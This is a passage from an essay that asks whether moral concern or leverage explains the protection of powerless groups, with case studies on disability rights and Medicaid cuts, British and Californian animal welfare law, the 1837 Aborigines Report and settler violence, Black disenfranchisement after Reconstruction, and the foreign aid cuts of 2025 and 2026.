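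This is better evidence of moral commitment than Section 504 or the 1990 act, because the costs are large and recur every year. At the end of the 1990s, American schools spent almost twice as much on the average disabled pupil as on one without a disability. But it is unclear how many legislators would have voted for a law that covered only children like Timothy. These children were included in a law that mostly helped others, who had better economic prospects.

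The children also had parents who could vote and sue. Severe disability can affect any family, rich or poor, so people with power were more likely to know and love a disabled person than to know an enslaved person in Jamaica. Robert Kennedy had a sister with an intellectual disability, and PARC's lawyer, Thomas Gilhool, had a brother in a state institution.

The Saxon survey shows that parents were not always such determined advocates. By 1971 American parents had been organising for two decades. They were more prosperous than German parents after the First World War, and well-known people had begun to write openly about their own disabled children. Parents' associations also meant that families did not have to face the burden alone. It is hard to say how much each of these changes mattered, but the children had no more leverage than before.

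### Funding and the courts in 2025 and 2026

Lack of funding now limits these rights more than open hostility does. In 1999 the Supreme Court ruled in *Olmstead v. L.C.* that keeping disabled people in institutions unnecessarily can be unlawful discrimination. Living at home often requires paid help, and most people who need it for years cannot afford it. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, pays for much of this help. But federal law requires states to cover nursing homes while leaving most home care optional. In 2024 about 710,000 people were on waiting lists or similar lists for Medicaid home care.

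In July 2025 Congress passed a budget law that the Congressional Budget Office expected to reduce federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years. The law does not abolish home care, but home care is among the optional services that states can cut most easily when they have to save money. Starting no later than January 2027, the law also requires many adults to show that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. Disabled people are exempt, but some will have to prove that they qualify for the exemption. North Carolina cut its payments to Medicaid providers in October 2025 because of a separate budget shortfall, then restored them in December after families and providers sued.

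In September 2024 Texas and sixteen other states challenged new federal rules under Section 504, and part of their complaint asked the court to declare Section 504 itself unconstitutional. Disabled people and parents protested, and several of the states' attorneys general said in 2025 that they did not want to abolish Section 504. In January 2026 Texas and eight other states filed a narrower complaint against the requirement to serve disabled people outside institutions where possible. That requirement matters most to people who need a lot of care, and meeting it can be expensive.

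In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that pupils suing schools for disability discrimination do not have to meet a stricter standard than other disabled people. The case concerned a girl with severe epilepsy whose school had refused to teach her in the evenings, when she had fewer seizures.

Outside the United States, the main legal standard is the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the General Assembly adopted in 2006. Disabled people's organisations helped draft it, and more than 190 parties have ratified it. In 2012 the US Senate fell five votes short of approving ratification. The convention gives disabled people the right to make their own decisions, with support if necessary, and to live in the community. Peru and Spain have since replaced much of their guardianship law, which allowed one person to make decisions for another.

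The committee that monitors the convention can investigate and criticise governments but cannot force them to act. Several European countries that have ratified it still let guardians or courts authorise the sterilisation of disabled people without their consent. In 2016 the committee found that Britain's welfare cuts had led to "grave or systematic violations" of disabled people's rights, and the British government rejected the finding.

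In 2025 the British government tried to tighten the rules for its main disability benefit, as the number of claimants and the cost were rising quickly. It dropped that change in July, after more than 120 of its own MPs backed a move to block the bill. It still roughly halved the extra payment for most new claimants who are too ill to work, starting in April 2026.

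## What moral commitment has won for animals

Disabled people had relatives who could vote and sue, and many campaigned for themselves. Animals cannot organise or bargain, and unlike children, they will never grow up to vote. Their protection depends on people's concern for them or on some other human interest, so their treatment is the clearest test of how much concern can achieve and how much people will give up to act on it.

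### Two centuries of British law

In 1822 the British Parliament passed one of the first national laws against cruelty to animals. Richard Martin, an Irish landowner and member of Parliament, sponsored the bill. Martin's Act let magistrates fine anyone up to £5 for wantonly beating or ill-treating a horse, a cow or a sheep. Bills against bull-baiting had failed in 1800 and 1802, and a broader bill against cruelty had failed in 1809.

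No public official had the job of enforcing the act, so Martin brought cases himself. In 1824 he and other reformers founded a society, now the RSPCA, whose donors paid for inspectors. Its first secretary, the clergyman Arthur Broome, went to prison for the society's debts.

Most of the people the inspectors prosecuted were poor men who drove cattle, carts or cabs for a living. Livestock owners also had some financial interest in the law, since a bruised bullock sold for less. As early as 1809, the clergyman Sydney Smith had mocked reformers for attacking the cruel pastimes of the poor while leaving foxhunting alone. The later laws in the table below spread the burden more widely, but few required much of the public.

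| Step | What it did | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Martin's Act, 1822 | Punished cruelty to horses, cattle and sheep | Drovers and drivers; donors who funded enforcement |
| Cruelty to Animals Act, 1835 | Banned bull-baiting and protected dogs | People who ran or enjoyed the fights |
| Cruelty to Animals Act, 1876 | Made scientists get a licence for painful experiments | Scientists, in paperwork and delay |
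| Ban on sow stalls, 1999 | Ended narrow stalls for pregnant pigs | Pig farmers |
| Fur Farming (Prohibition) Act, 2000 | Closed the last dozen or so mink farms in England and Wales | Taxpayers, who compensated the farmers |
| Hunting Act, 2004 | Banned most hunting of wild mammals with dogs | People who hunted |
| Animal Welfare Act, 2006 | Gave owners a duty to meet their animals' needs | Owners |
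| Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act, 2022 | Set up a committee to examine how policies affect animals | Almost nobody |

The ban on sow stalls cost the most. British farmers had to rebuild their sheds, while competitors abroad kept using stalls and British shops kept selling imported bacon. Britain's breeding herd shrank by about 40% in the decade after 1997, although a strong pound and outbreaks of disease also hurt farmers. Britain had ended a practice at home but still bought its products from abroad, as it had with slave-grown sugar after 1846.

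The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises that vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and lobsters can feel. Ministers must reply to the Animal Sentience Committee's reports within three months, but they do not have to change any policy. The act did not stop cooks from boiling lobsters alive.

### Where protection stops

A British court can now send someone to prison for up to five years for cruelty to a dog. Animal cruelty is a felony in every US state, and in 2019 Congress made the worst acts a federal crime. The federal law exempts customary farming practices and slaughter for food, and most state cruelty laws exempt customary farming in some form.

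Exemptions for customary practices let the industry set its own standard. If most pig farmers cut off piglets' tails without pain relief, the practice is customary and therefore legal. The Department of Agriculture also interprets the American law on humane slaughter to exclude chickens, which make up more than nine in ten of the land animals that Americans slaughter.

British animal cruelty law has no general exemption for farming, though the Animal Welfare Act exempts anything that happens in the normal course of fishing. A prosecutor has to show that the suffering was unnecessary. In the 1980s Peter Roberts, founder of the campaign group Compassion in World Farming, prosecuted a Sussex priory for keeping calves in narrow crates, and lost. Ministers banned the crates from 1990.

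According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten times as many as in 1961. Roughly nine in ten are chickens. Fish are harder to count because governments record them by weight. Alison Mood and Phil Brooke estimate from those weights that fishers caught 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish a year from 2000 to 2019, and that farms killed 78 to 171 billion fish in 2019.

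People may protect dogs better than pigs because they like dogs more, or because protecting pigs costs more. Rabbits help separate these explanations, since Europeans both keep them as pets and farm them. Farmed rabbits are as appealing as pet rabbits and can suffer just as much, yet farmers are allowed to keep them in cages too low for them to stand upright. This suggests that cost matters a good deal, although people may also avoid thinking about an animal's feelings when they want to eat it.

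### Cages for hens and crates for pigs

The European Union's ban on barren battery cages went beyond punishing individual cruelty and changed how a whole industry keeps hens. These cages gave each hen less space than a sheet of A4 paper. The EU adopted the ban in 1999 and gave farmers until 2012 to comply, but thirteen member states missed the deadline. The ban allowed "enriched" cages, which are somewhat larger and have a perch and a nest. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that 135.2 million hens, 34.5% of the EU's flock, were in enriched cages in 2025. The rest lived outside cages.

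California went further in 2018, when about 63% of voters approved Proposition 12. It bans the sale of eggs, veal and whole cuts of pork from animals kept in very close confinement. A pregnant sow must have at least 24 square feet and be able to turn around, which rules out gestation crates, as sow stalls are called in America. The law covers sales, so farmers in Iowa must meet the standard to sell to Californians. California therefore avoided the trouble Britain had with imported bacon.

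The pork industry sued and lost 5–4 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The industry had argued that out-of-state firms would bear most of the cost, since California imports almost all its pork. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote, in a part of his opinion that only two colleagues joined, that judges are not equipped to weigh such costs against Californians' moral and health interests, and that voters and their representatives should make that choice.

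Californians appear to have paid at least some of the cost of Proposition 12 themselves, which makes it better evidence of moral commitment than if outsiders had paid for it all. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compares supermarket prices in California with those in most other states before and after full enforcement began in January 2024. The gap widened by 72.7 cents a pound and was still wide two years later. The law is the most likely cause, because the price of sausage, which it exempts, did not change relative to other states. California's share of American pork purchases fell from 8.5% to 7.1%.

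Over those two years, shoppers in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, paid an extra $403.1 million. Farmers received only 30.2% of this through higher prices, and meatpackers received 15.7%. The remaining 54.1% was added between the packing plant and the checkout, so shoppers paid far more than the reform itself required.

The two states have about 46 million people, so the cost is a little over $4 per person a year. The cost per animal is much higher. The United States has about six million breeding sows, and pork that meets the standard makes up 5.3% of the wholesale market. If the same share of sows live on farms that comply, shoppers pay roughly $600 a year for each of about 320,000 sows. A reform can therefore be expensive for each animal it helps and still pass easily if enough people share the cost.

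### Pressure borrowed from customers

Since about 2015, campaigners have directed much of their effort at companies instead of legislatures. They ask a restaurant chain or supermarket to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and threaten to publish footage from its suppliers if it refuses.

In a hypothetical case, cage-free eggs would cost a restaurant chain an extra $1 million a year, while a campaign would drive away customers who bring in $2 million of profit. The chain saves money by giving in, even if its managers and most of its customers care nothing about hens. The hens have no leverage of their own, so campaigners rely on the leverage of customers who could eat elsewhere.

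Rethink Priorities' *Historical farmed animal welfare ballot initiatives* estimates that campaigns aimed at companies spared hens about four times as much suffering per dollar as ballot initiatives did. The estimate has a wide range and depends on judgments about how bad each kind of housing is.

Investors can apply pressure too, but mostly when they fear that a scandal or a disease outbreak will cost them money. In 2022 the billionaire Carl Icahn tried to replace two directors of McDonald's because the company had been slow to remove gestation crates from its supply chain. He won about 1% of shareholders' votes.

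Companies have kept many of their cage-free egg pledges. The Open Wing Alliance, the coalition behind many of the campaigns, counted 92% of the pledges due by the end of 2024 as fulfilled. McDonald's reached its American target about two years early. But that count excludes pledges due in 2025, including some by the largest American grocers. Walmart warned years in advance that it would probably miss its target, and Kroger weakened its own. The share of American hens kept outside cages rose from about 7% in 2015 to more than 40% in 2025, a large increase but well short of what the companies had together promised.

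More expensive pledges have fared worse. Hundreds of companies promised to switch by 2024 or 2026 to chickens that grow more slowly and have more room. The consultancy ADAS, working for the European poultry industry, estimated that the switch would add 37.5% to the cost of producing a kilo of chicken. Few companies have come close to keeping their promises.

### Voting one way and shopping another

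In 2008, ten years before Proposition 12, 63% of California voters supported a ban on small cages for hens, although 90 to 95% of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages, according to the agricultural economist Jayson Lusk. Economists call this difference the vote-buy gap.

A person can vote to ban cages and still buy eggs from caged hens without being a hypocrite, because the two choices have different consequences. In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) treat buying eggs as a private decision and voting as a decision about a public good. Suppose a town has 1,000 residents, and each eats the eggs of one hen. Keeping a hen out of a cage adds $15 a year to the cost of her eggs, and each resident would pay 2 cents a year for each hen freed. Buying cage-free eggs would cost a resident an extra $15 and free one hen, which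 is worth only 2 cents to her, so she buys the cheaper eggs. A ban would also cost her $15, but it would free all 1,000 hens, which is worth $20 to her, so she votes for it.

According to this explanation, people can sincerely want a ban while caring very little about any one hen. Their concern is enough to win a vote because a single law helps so many hens at once.

Other explanations are less flattering. Lusk reports that another economist, Glynn Tonsor, called the result an unfunded mandate, because voters made farmers adopt methods that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for. Voters who expect farmers to bear the cost are not offering to sacrifice anything. Some shoppers may also not have known how hens lived. *The effect of proposition 2 on the demand for eggs in California* (Lusk, 2010) found that demand for cage-free and organic eggs in San Francisco and Oakland rose in the months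 before the vote and in response to articles about it.

In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) reproduced the choice in a laboratory, where people spent real money on snacks, some made with eggs from caged hens. The trade publication WATTAgNet reports Lusk's conclusion that people who never buy eggs do not account for the gap between votes and purchases. That explanation was unlikely because 94% of American households buy eggs.

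Because of this gap, campaigners should not judge the movement's progress by diets alone. In Gallup's polls, about 6% of Americans called themselves vegetarian in 1999 and about 4% in 2023, but over the same period voters and companies moved more than a hundred million hens out of cages.

### Congress and Brussels in 2026

Pork producers who lost in the Supreme Court turned to Congress, which can override state laws on trade. In April 2026 the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision called the Save Our Bacon Act, which would have cancelled California's rules for pork from other states. The Senate's version left it out. *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (Cameron, 2026) reported that leaders of the agriculture committees released an agreed text on 6 December, which Congress still had to pass as part of a spending package due by 11 December. The agreed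 text also omitted the provision. Humane World Action Fund's *Major victory for farmed animals* (2026) counts this as the fifth failed attempt since 2008 to override such laws.

Moral commitment was only part of the defence of Proposition 12. Moynihan (2026), in *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’*, interviewed Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer who gets about 5% more for the hogs he sells in California. Farmers who have rebuilt their barns would lose that premium if the law fell, so the law has given them a financial interest in keeping it. Humane World Action Fund lists more than 5,300 farmers and producers among those who opposed an override.

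The campaigners also appealed to motives unrelated to the welfare of pigs. Animal Wellness Action and the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026) opens with the danger of Chinese and Brazilian control of American pork, then turns to states' rights. Like Kang Youwei's campaign against footbinding, it combines a moral cause with national pride.

Nearly 1.4 million people signed End the Cage Age, a petition asking the EU to ban cages for pigs, calves, rabbits, hens and other farmed birds. In 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023, but it never did. In the meantime, food prices had jumped after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and in early 2024 farmers blocked roads across Europe.

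The petitioners sued, and the Commission told the court that its timetable had been indicative, not binding, according to The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission*. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken its duty by failing to set a new timetable. The European Institute for Animal Law & Policy points out in *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026) that the court did not order a ban and that the Commission may still change its mind. The institute worries that the ruling will discourage the Commission from giving dates in future.

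The European Commission had already announced a narrower plan in July. Its *End the Cage Age* page lists new rules for hens and meat chickens by the end of 2026 and for pigs by mid-2027. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after “historic victory”* (2026) notes that the plan leaves out ducks and rabbits.

A leaked draft of the rules for hens would give farmers twelve years, probably until 2040, to remove existing cages. It would also end the killing of newly hatched male chicks, about 330 million a year, which are useless to the egg industry. The Commission estimates, according to FarmingUK, that these changes would add about 0.3 euro cents to the cost of producing an egg and 0.53% to its price. Shoppers would hardly notice the increase, but farmers who own cages would have to pay for new buildings. Like the planters in 1833, those farmers have more reason to organise than shoppers, who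 would share a small cost.

### Horses after the tractor

Farmers keep hens and pigs because they are valuable. Working horses show what can happen to a group when that value disappears. Around 1915 the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. Most pulled ploughs and wagons, and growing feed for them all took about a quarter of the country's harvested cropland. Then cars, trucks and tractors took over the work, and by 1960 about three million horses and mules were left.

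Owners sold many of the unwanted horses for slaughter, and companies made them into dog food, chicken feed and fertiliser and exported some of the meat. But the population fell by an average of just under 5% a year, and a horse can live for twenty years or more, so much of the decline could have come from farmers no longer breeding replacements. No law protected horses from slaughter or required farmers to keep breeding them, and keeping millions of idle horses would have used land that farmers could now plant with crops to sell.

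The horses that remain generally live much better than working horses did. In nineteenth-century cities, streetcar horses typically wore out in four or five years. The American Horse Council estimated the country's horse population at about 6.6 million in 2023, and most horses are now companions or sporting animals. The last American slaughterhouses for horses closed in 2007, and Congress has since kept new ones from opening by refusing to pay for inspections. Dealers still send thousands of horses a year to slaughter in Canada and Mexico.

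The government even supports horses that nobody uses. In 1971 Congress voted unanimously to protect the wild horses of the West. Ranchers want the grass for their cattle, so the Bureau of Land Management removes horses from the range and keeps more than 60,000 of them in corrals and pastures. This costs over $100 million a year, or about $1,700 a horse. Americans get nothing from these animals except the knowledge that they are alive. This is a clear case of moral commitment, perhaps mixed with nostalgia, and it is affordable because there are so few horses.

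People became kinder to horses once they no longer needed their work, as happened with the children in Zelizer's history, but the same change left far fewer horses. Chickens never lost their economic value. Their numbers soared, and most of them live in worse conditions than farm horses ever did.

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that human labour would lose its importance in production, just as horses had when the tractor arrived. Horses had become steadily cheaper relative to the machines, but once their work was worth less than their feed, no fall in their price could keep them employed.

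Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee replied in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). They accept that machines may one day do most work more cheaply than people can, but argue that people, unlike horses, own capital and so can receive income from the machines. People can also vote to share that income more widely, or revolt if they get too little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that a small minority owns most capital, which makes the vote especially important.

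Their reply, which does not depend on anyone's kindness, is that people will keep some leverage after their labour loses its value. Horses had no leverage to keep, because their labour had never given them any.

### Too expensive or too early

The simplest reading of this record is that people protect animals when doing so requires little sacrifice and stop when it requires more. They imprison those who torture dogs, and they pay a few dollars a year for roomier pens, but they still kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food.

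Defenders of the movement can reply that it is still young. The campaign against factory farming began in earnest in 1964 with Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines*. Slavery had existed for thousands of years before anyone organised against it, and the House of Commons repeatedly defeated abolition bills before 1807. Reforms for animals have also become more demanding, from a fine for beating a horse in 1822 to a California rule in 2018 that changed how farmers in other states keep pigs.

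Votes on more costly proposals help to separate the two readings. In 2022 about 63% of voters in Switzerland, the first country to get rid of battery cages, rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years and hold imports to the same standard. In 2024 about 85% of voters in Sonoma County, California, rejected a ban on large animal farms, six years after the state had approved Proposition 12 by a wide margin. Support fell sharply when voters faced the loss of farms and a steep rise in prices, even in places where many people clearly cared about animals.

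These defeats favour the explanation from cost, but only moderately, because a cause that loses an early vote may still win later. Californians supported cage bans by about the same margin in 2008 and 2018, although the second ban was stricter, so concern may have grown enough to offset the higher cost. But the number of vegetarians has held steady and the number of animals killed has grown, so there is little sign that attitudes have changed enough to end factory farming while doing so costs anything like what it does now.

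A cheap substitute for meat would better test whether cost or indifference is the main obstacle to banning factory farms. If meat grown from cells cost no more than chicken and tasted the same, people could give up factory farms with little sacrifice. Bans on the farms would then probably follow quickly if cost was the main obstacle, and slowly if most people did not care. At least seven American states have already banned the sale of cell-grown meat, with cattle farmers among the strongest supporters.

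## Where protection failed or was withdrawn

Most of the groups discussed so far eventually gained something, which can make protection seem more likely than it is. The cases below turned out badly, although each began with experienced advocates, the right to vote, or a programme that had already saved millions of lives.

### The abolitionists' next campaign

In July 1834, within a year of voting to end slavery, the House of Commons unanimously asked the king to secure justice for the native inhabitants of Britain's colonies. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the abolitionists in the Commons, then chaired a select committee on the subject from 1835 to 1837. In many colonies, settlers wanted these peoples' land but had little use for their labour. If the abolitionists' moral commitment was the main cause of emancipation, they should have been able to win something substantial for native peoples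 too.

The *Aborigines Report* (1837) said that the oppression of native peoples caused misery comparable to that of slavery, but that Britain had less excuse for it. Slavery was ancient and major interests depended on it, whereas Parliament had never approved the mistreatment of native peoples and nobody had a legal right to continue it. The report also said that treating them justly would benefit Britain financially, because frontier wars were expensive and peaceful neighbours would buy British goods.

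Its first recommendation was to keep native peoples out of the control of colonial legislatures, since settlers had disputes with them and could not judge those disputes fairly. It also recommended that Britain void private purchases of native land, stop governors from annexing territory without Parliament's consent, and spend part of the money from land sales on education and protection. It proposed officials for Australia called protectors, who would learn Aboriginal languages, prosecute crimes against Aboriginal people and claim land for their support.

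The committee did not ask settlers to return what they had taken. It noted that buyers in London had paid at least 12 shillings an acre for land in South Australia before any European had settled there, and that the people who lived on it had received nothing. But it thought that Britain needed somewhere to send its surplus population, and that its existing colonies had plenty of vacant land. It therefore accepted settlement and tried to prevent the violence and fraud that settlement led to.

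### What the protectors could do

Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary and an ally of Buxton, appointed a chief protector and four assistants for the Port Phillip District, now the state of Victoria. Parliament had paid slaveholders nearly 500 times what was spent on the scheme, which eMelbourne's *Port Phillip Protectorate* puts at £24,000 up to 1843 and £17,000 over the next seven years.

*The Context*, a chapter of the book *‘I Succeeded Once’*, describes how a misread order delayed the assistants at the start. George Gipps, the governor in Sydney, ordered four bullocks for each assistant to carry his family and supplies inland. An official in Melbourne thought the order meant one each. One bullock could not pull a loaded cart, so the assistants stayed in town for months.

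One of them, William Thomas, asked in 1839 for the money from the sale of a former Aboriginal reserve, so that the people who had used the reserve could buy cattle. The authorities kept the money. In 1841 he asked Gipps to let Aboriginal people give evidence in court and to grant the Boonwurrung people a reserve in their own country, but Gipps refused.

*Philanthropy or Patronage?* (Furphy, 2020) describes how another assistant, Charles Sievwright, tried and failed to prosecute settlers for violence. Settlers detested him, and the government dismissed him in 1842 amid accusations about his private life. In October 1840 soldiers drove more than 300 Kulin people into a stockade, although Thomas had refused to hand over hostages. A third assistant, Edward Parker, got most of them released.

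Courts could punish settlers' violence. In 1838 a Sydney jury acquitted the men accused of murdering at least 28 Aboriginal people at Myall Creek, but a second jury convicted seven, and the government hanged them. Such convictions remained rare, and many colonists were furious about the trials and the protectors.

The protectors soon lost their support in London as well. Glenelg had to resign in February 1839, and his successor gave two similar posts in Western Australia to well-connected men with no record of concern for Aboriginal people. One of them, Charles Symmons, concentrated on punishing Aboriginal people for crimes against settlers' property. In 1849 the governor changed his title to Guardian of Aborigines and Protector of Settlers.

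Gipps cut the budget of the Port Phillip protectorate in 1843, and the colonial government closed the protectorate in 1849. Britain granted several Australian colonies self-government in the 1850s. This gave settlers control over Aboriginal people, which Buxton's committee had wanted to prevent.

Boucher and Russell (2015), in *Settler Colonial Governance in Nineteenth-Century Victoria*, estimate that violence and disease reduced Victoria's Aboriginal population from between 10,000 and 15,000 in 1835 to about 1,900 in 1850. By then there were more than 75,000 settlers, and by 1861 almost 540,000. Mulvaney reported in 1959 that people at the time had put the 1835 Aboriginal population at only about 5,000. Even on that figure, it had fallen by about 60% by 1850.

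### Why the settlers prevailed

Slavery depended on the law. Once Parliament stopped recognising people as property, a planter could no longer sell a child or have the authorities return a runaway. Settlers in Australia needed much less legal help to take land. They kept Aboriginal people away from water, killed their dogs and filled their hunting grounds with sheep. As late as 1848 the British government insisted that grazing leases did not end Aboriginal people's right to hunt, but this made little difference in practice. To protect Aboriginal people, Britain would have had to police its colonists across an enormous frontier.

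Settlers in Australia also had more to lose each year, and more power to resist, because the wool trade was growing and thousands of new settlers were arriving. By contrast, the planters' industry was shrinking by 1833, and Parliament could buy them out.

*The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines* (Edmonds and Laidlaw, 2019) describes how the Quaker James Backhouse posted the committee's report to at least 26 influential people in the Australian colonies. Many recipients, including Quakers and clergy who shared the abolitionists' beliefs, still took a great deal of Aboriginal land. Opposing slavery had meant little more than higher sugar prices for most British Quakers, but these colonists would have had to give up their farms to respect Aboriginal ownership.

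Others justified themselves by denying that Aboriginal people lost anything of value. *‘Country Belonging to Me’* quotes the landowner James Macarthur, who claimed in 1849 that they had neither used the land properly nor valued it. Macarthur's claim, like Hoche's about disabled patients, reduces B in the inequality.

The public was also less involved than in the campaign against slavery, which had produced mass petitions. The Aborigines Protection Society, which Buxton led, complained in 1837 that the British public was largely indifferent. This makes it hard to say how much of the failure was due to the cost of protection and how much to weaker public concern.

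People who could fight did somewhat better. In 1835 Glenelg refused to let the governor of the Cape Colony, in southern Africa, keep about 7,000 square miles that he had taken from the Xhosa. Glenelg had moral reasons, but the Xhosa had just fought a war that cost Britain about £240,000, so returning the land was also likely to save money. Britain annexed the land again in 1847.

The Australian case supports the milder form of the leverage view. Buxton and his allies cared enough to obtain officials, salaries and good instructions, but they could not make settlers give up the land.

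### California

In California, the government paid for violence against Indians. The United States seized the territory from Mexico in 1846, and the gold rush began two years later. UCLA's *An American Genocide*, a description of historian Benjamin Madley's book of the same name, reports that California's Indian population fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873.

USC Dornsife's *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians* notes that many California Indians died of disease and hunger, but settlers also killed, abducted and enslaved them. Madley estimates that vigilantes, state militiamen and federal soldiers killed between 9,000 and 16,000, and probably many more, according to History News Network. Blakemore reports his finding that the state spent about $1.7 million on the killings. Congress later repaid much of the cost of California's militia campaigns.

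In 1851 and 1852 federal officials negotiated eighteen treaties that would have reserved some land for Californian tribes, but Californian politicians objected that the land was valuable, and the US Senate refused to ratify any of the treaties. A state law of 1850 barred courts from convicting a white person on an Indian's testimony, so, as in Port Phillip, most witnesses to settlers' crimes could do nothing about them in court.

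### Land and labour

The historian Patrick Wolfe argued in *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006) that colonists who wanted people's labour had a reason to keep them alive and under control, while colonists who wanted land had a reason to remove them. He thought American racial rules reflected this difference. Slaveholders gained from counting anyone with a Black ancestor as Black, because an enslaved woman's children added to their property. But a Native American with white ancestors often counted as less Native, which reduced the number of people with a claim to land.

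Some groups have even less leverage than field hands. A settler who only wants pasture loses nothing if the people living on the land refuse to work for him, and he gains if they leave.

Colonists in many places wanted native people's labour. California's ranchers wanted Indian workers. The state entered the Union in 1850 without slavery, but a law that year let white residents take custody of Indian children and hire out Indian adults convicted of vagrancy. Cattle stations in northern Australia relied on Aboriginal stockmen well into the twentieth century. Buxton's committee proposed limiting native people's labour contracts to a year, because colonists in some places had turned such contracts into something close to slavery.

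Other critics object to the theory's emphasis. *World Turned Outside* points out that writers in this tradition use Australia as their main example, which may make other colonies seem more like Australia than they were. *A Structure, Not an Event* adds that scholars who cite Wolfe but ignore Indigenous people's own history can end up writing as if those people had disappeared. In *The Settler Complex*, Wolfe later gave more attention to settlers' dependence on other people's work.

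These objections weaken the contrast as a way to classify whole colonies, but it still applies to particular relationships. California is another place where demand for workers led to coercion rather than protection.

### How Black Southerners lost the vote

In 1867, after the American Civil War, Congress gave Black men in the South the vote, a form of leverage that Aboriginal Australians lacked. In 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment banned racial discrimination in voting. About 2,000 Black men held public office during Reconstruction, the period when the federal government oversaw the defeated South. These gains did not last, contrary to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that people are hard to exclude once they can vote.

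Northern Republicans supported Black voting partly on principle and partly because they needed the votes. Ulysses S. Grant won the presidency in 1868 by about 300,000 votes, and Black Southerners probably gave him more votes than that. When the Ku Klux Klan tried to terrorise these voters, Congress made such intimidation a federal crime. In 1871 Grant sent troops into parts of South Carolina, where soldiers and prosecutors largely broke up the Klan.

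That willingness faded after a financial crash in 1873. The Democrats, who opposed Reconstruction, won the House of Representatives the next year. After a white militia killed dozens of Black men at Colfax, Louisiana, in April 1873, federal prosecutors convicted three of the attackers, but the Supreme Court threw out the convictions in 1876. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes ordered soldiers to stop guarding the last Republican state governments in the South, and those governments collapsed.

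Violence and fraud made Black voting much less effective, but Louisiana still had 130,334 registered Black voters in 1896. Two years later the state adopted a new constitution that required voters to pass a literacy test or own property worth $300. It exempted men who had been able to vote before 1867, along with their sons and grandsons, and almost all of these men were white. The number of registered Black voters fell to 5,320 by 1900 and 1,342 by 1904.

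Congress had a chance to protect Black voters in the South in 1890, when the House passed a bill for federal supervision of elections by 155 votes to 149. Some Republican senators from western states cared more about silver, which their states mined, and helped Democrats shelve the bill. In 1894 Congress repealed most of the earlier laws enforcing voting rights. From 1896 Republicans could win national elections comfortably without the South, so they had less reason to defend their Black supporters there.

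The courts did not help either. Jackson Giles, a Black man from Alabama, sued to have himself and thousands of others registered to vote. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Giles v. Harris* (1903). Justice Holmes, who later wrote the decision in *Buck v. Bell*, reasoned that a court order would be useless if the white population was determined to stop Black people from voting. He told Giles to seek a remedy from the state's voters or the political branches of government, even though Giles could not vote.

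In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (2012), the economist Suresh Naidu compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders as states introduced literacy tests and poll taxes for voters. The restrictions reduced the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23% and had no clear effect on white schools. Neighbouring counties may have differed in other ways, but the contrast between Black and white schools suggests that Black voters had been protecting Black children's schooling.

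Southern landowners needed Black workers throughout this period, but that did not protect Black workers' right to vote. Moral commitment was too weak to sustain that right once Republicans no longer had a political interest in it. Economic hardship may help explain the retreat of the 1870s, as Buchanan and Powell's theory suggests, but the economy was recovering when Louisiana changed its constitution to disenfranchise Black voters in 1898.

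Congress did not restore effective protection until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. By then, millions of Black Southerners had moved to northern and western states, where they could vote and both parties competed for their support.

### What foreign aid achieved

Foreign aid is probably the largest current transfer from governments to people who cannot vote for them. Donors often hope for trade, allies or fewer refugees in return, so not all of it is evidence of moral commitment. Aid has also taken only a small share of donors' national income. Even Norway, the most generous donor in Kaufmann and Pape's comparison of aid with the campaign against the slave trade, gave an average of only 1%.

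President George W. Bush proposed PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, in 2003, when few Africans with HIV could afford treatment. Evangelical Christians, AIDS activists and members of both parties supported it. By 2024 it was helping to provide medicine to more than 20 million people, at a cost of roughly $20 a year per American.

The US government credits the programme with saving about 26 million lives, based on a model. In a 2012 study, Eran Bendavid and colleagues used household surveys to compare nine African countries where the programme was concentrated with eighteen others. Adults' odds of dying fell by about 16% more in the nine countries, equivalent to about 740,000 deaths prevented between 2004 and 2008. Other improvements in those countries could explain part of the difference, but HIV drugs are so effective that a large benefit is easy to believe.

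### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Donald Trump paused American foreign aid. His administration later exempted some life-saving work, but many clinics had already lost staff or supplies. In March the administration cancelled about 83% of the programmes run by USAID, the main American aid agency, and in July it closed the agency.

Other donors cut aid too. Britain decided to reduce its aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027 to pay for defence, which also fits Buchanan and Powell's theory. According to the OECD's preliminary figures, aid from its main group of donors fell by about 23% in real terms in 2025, to $174 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income. American aid fell by more than half.

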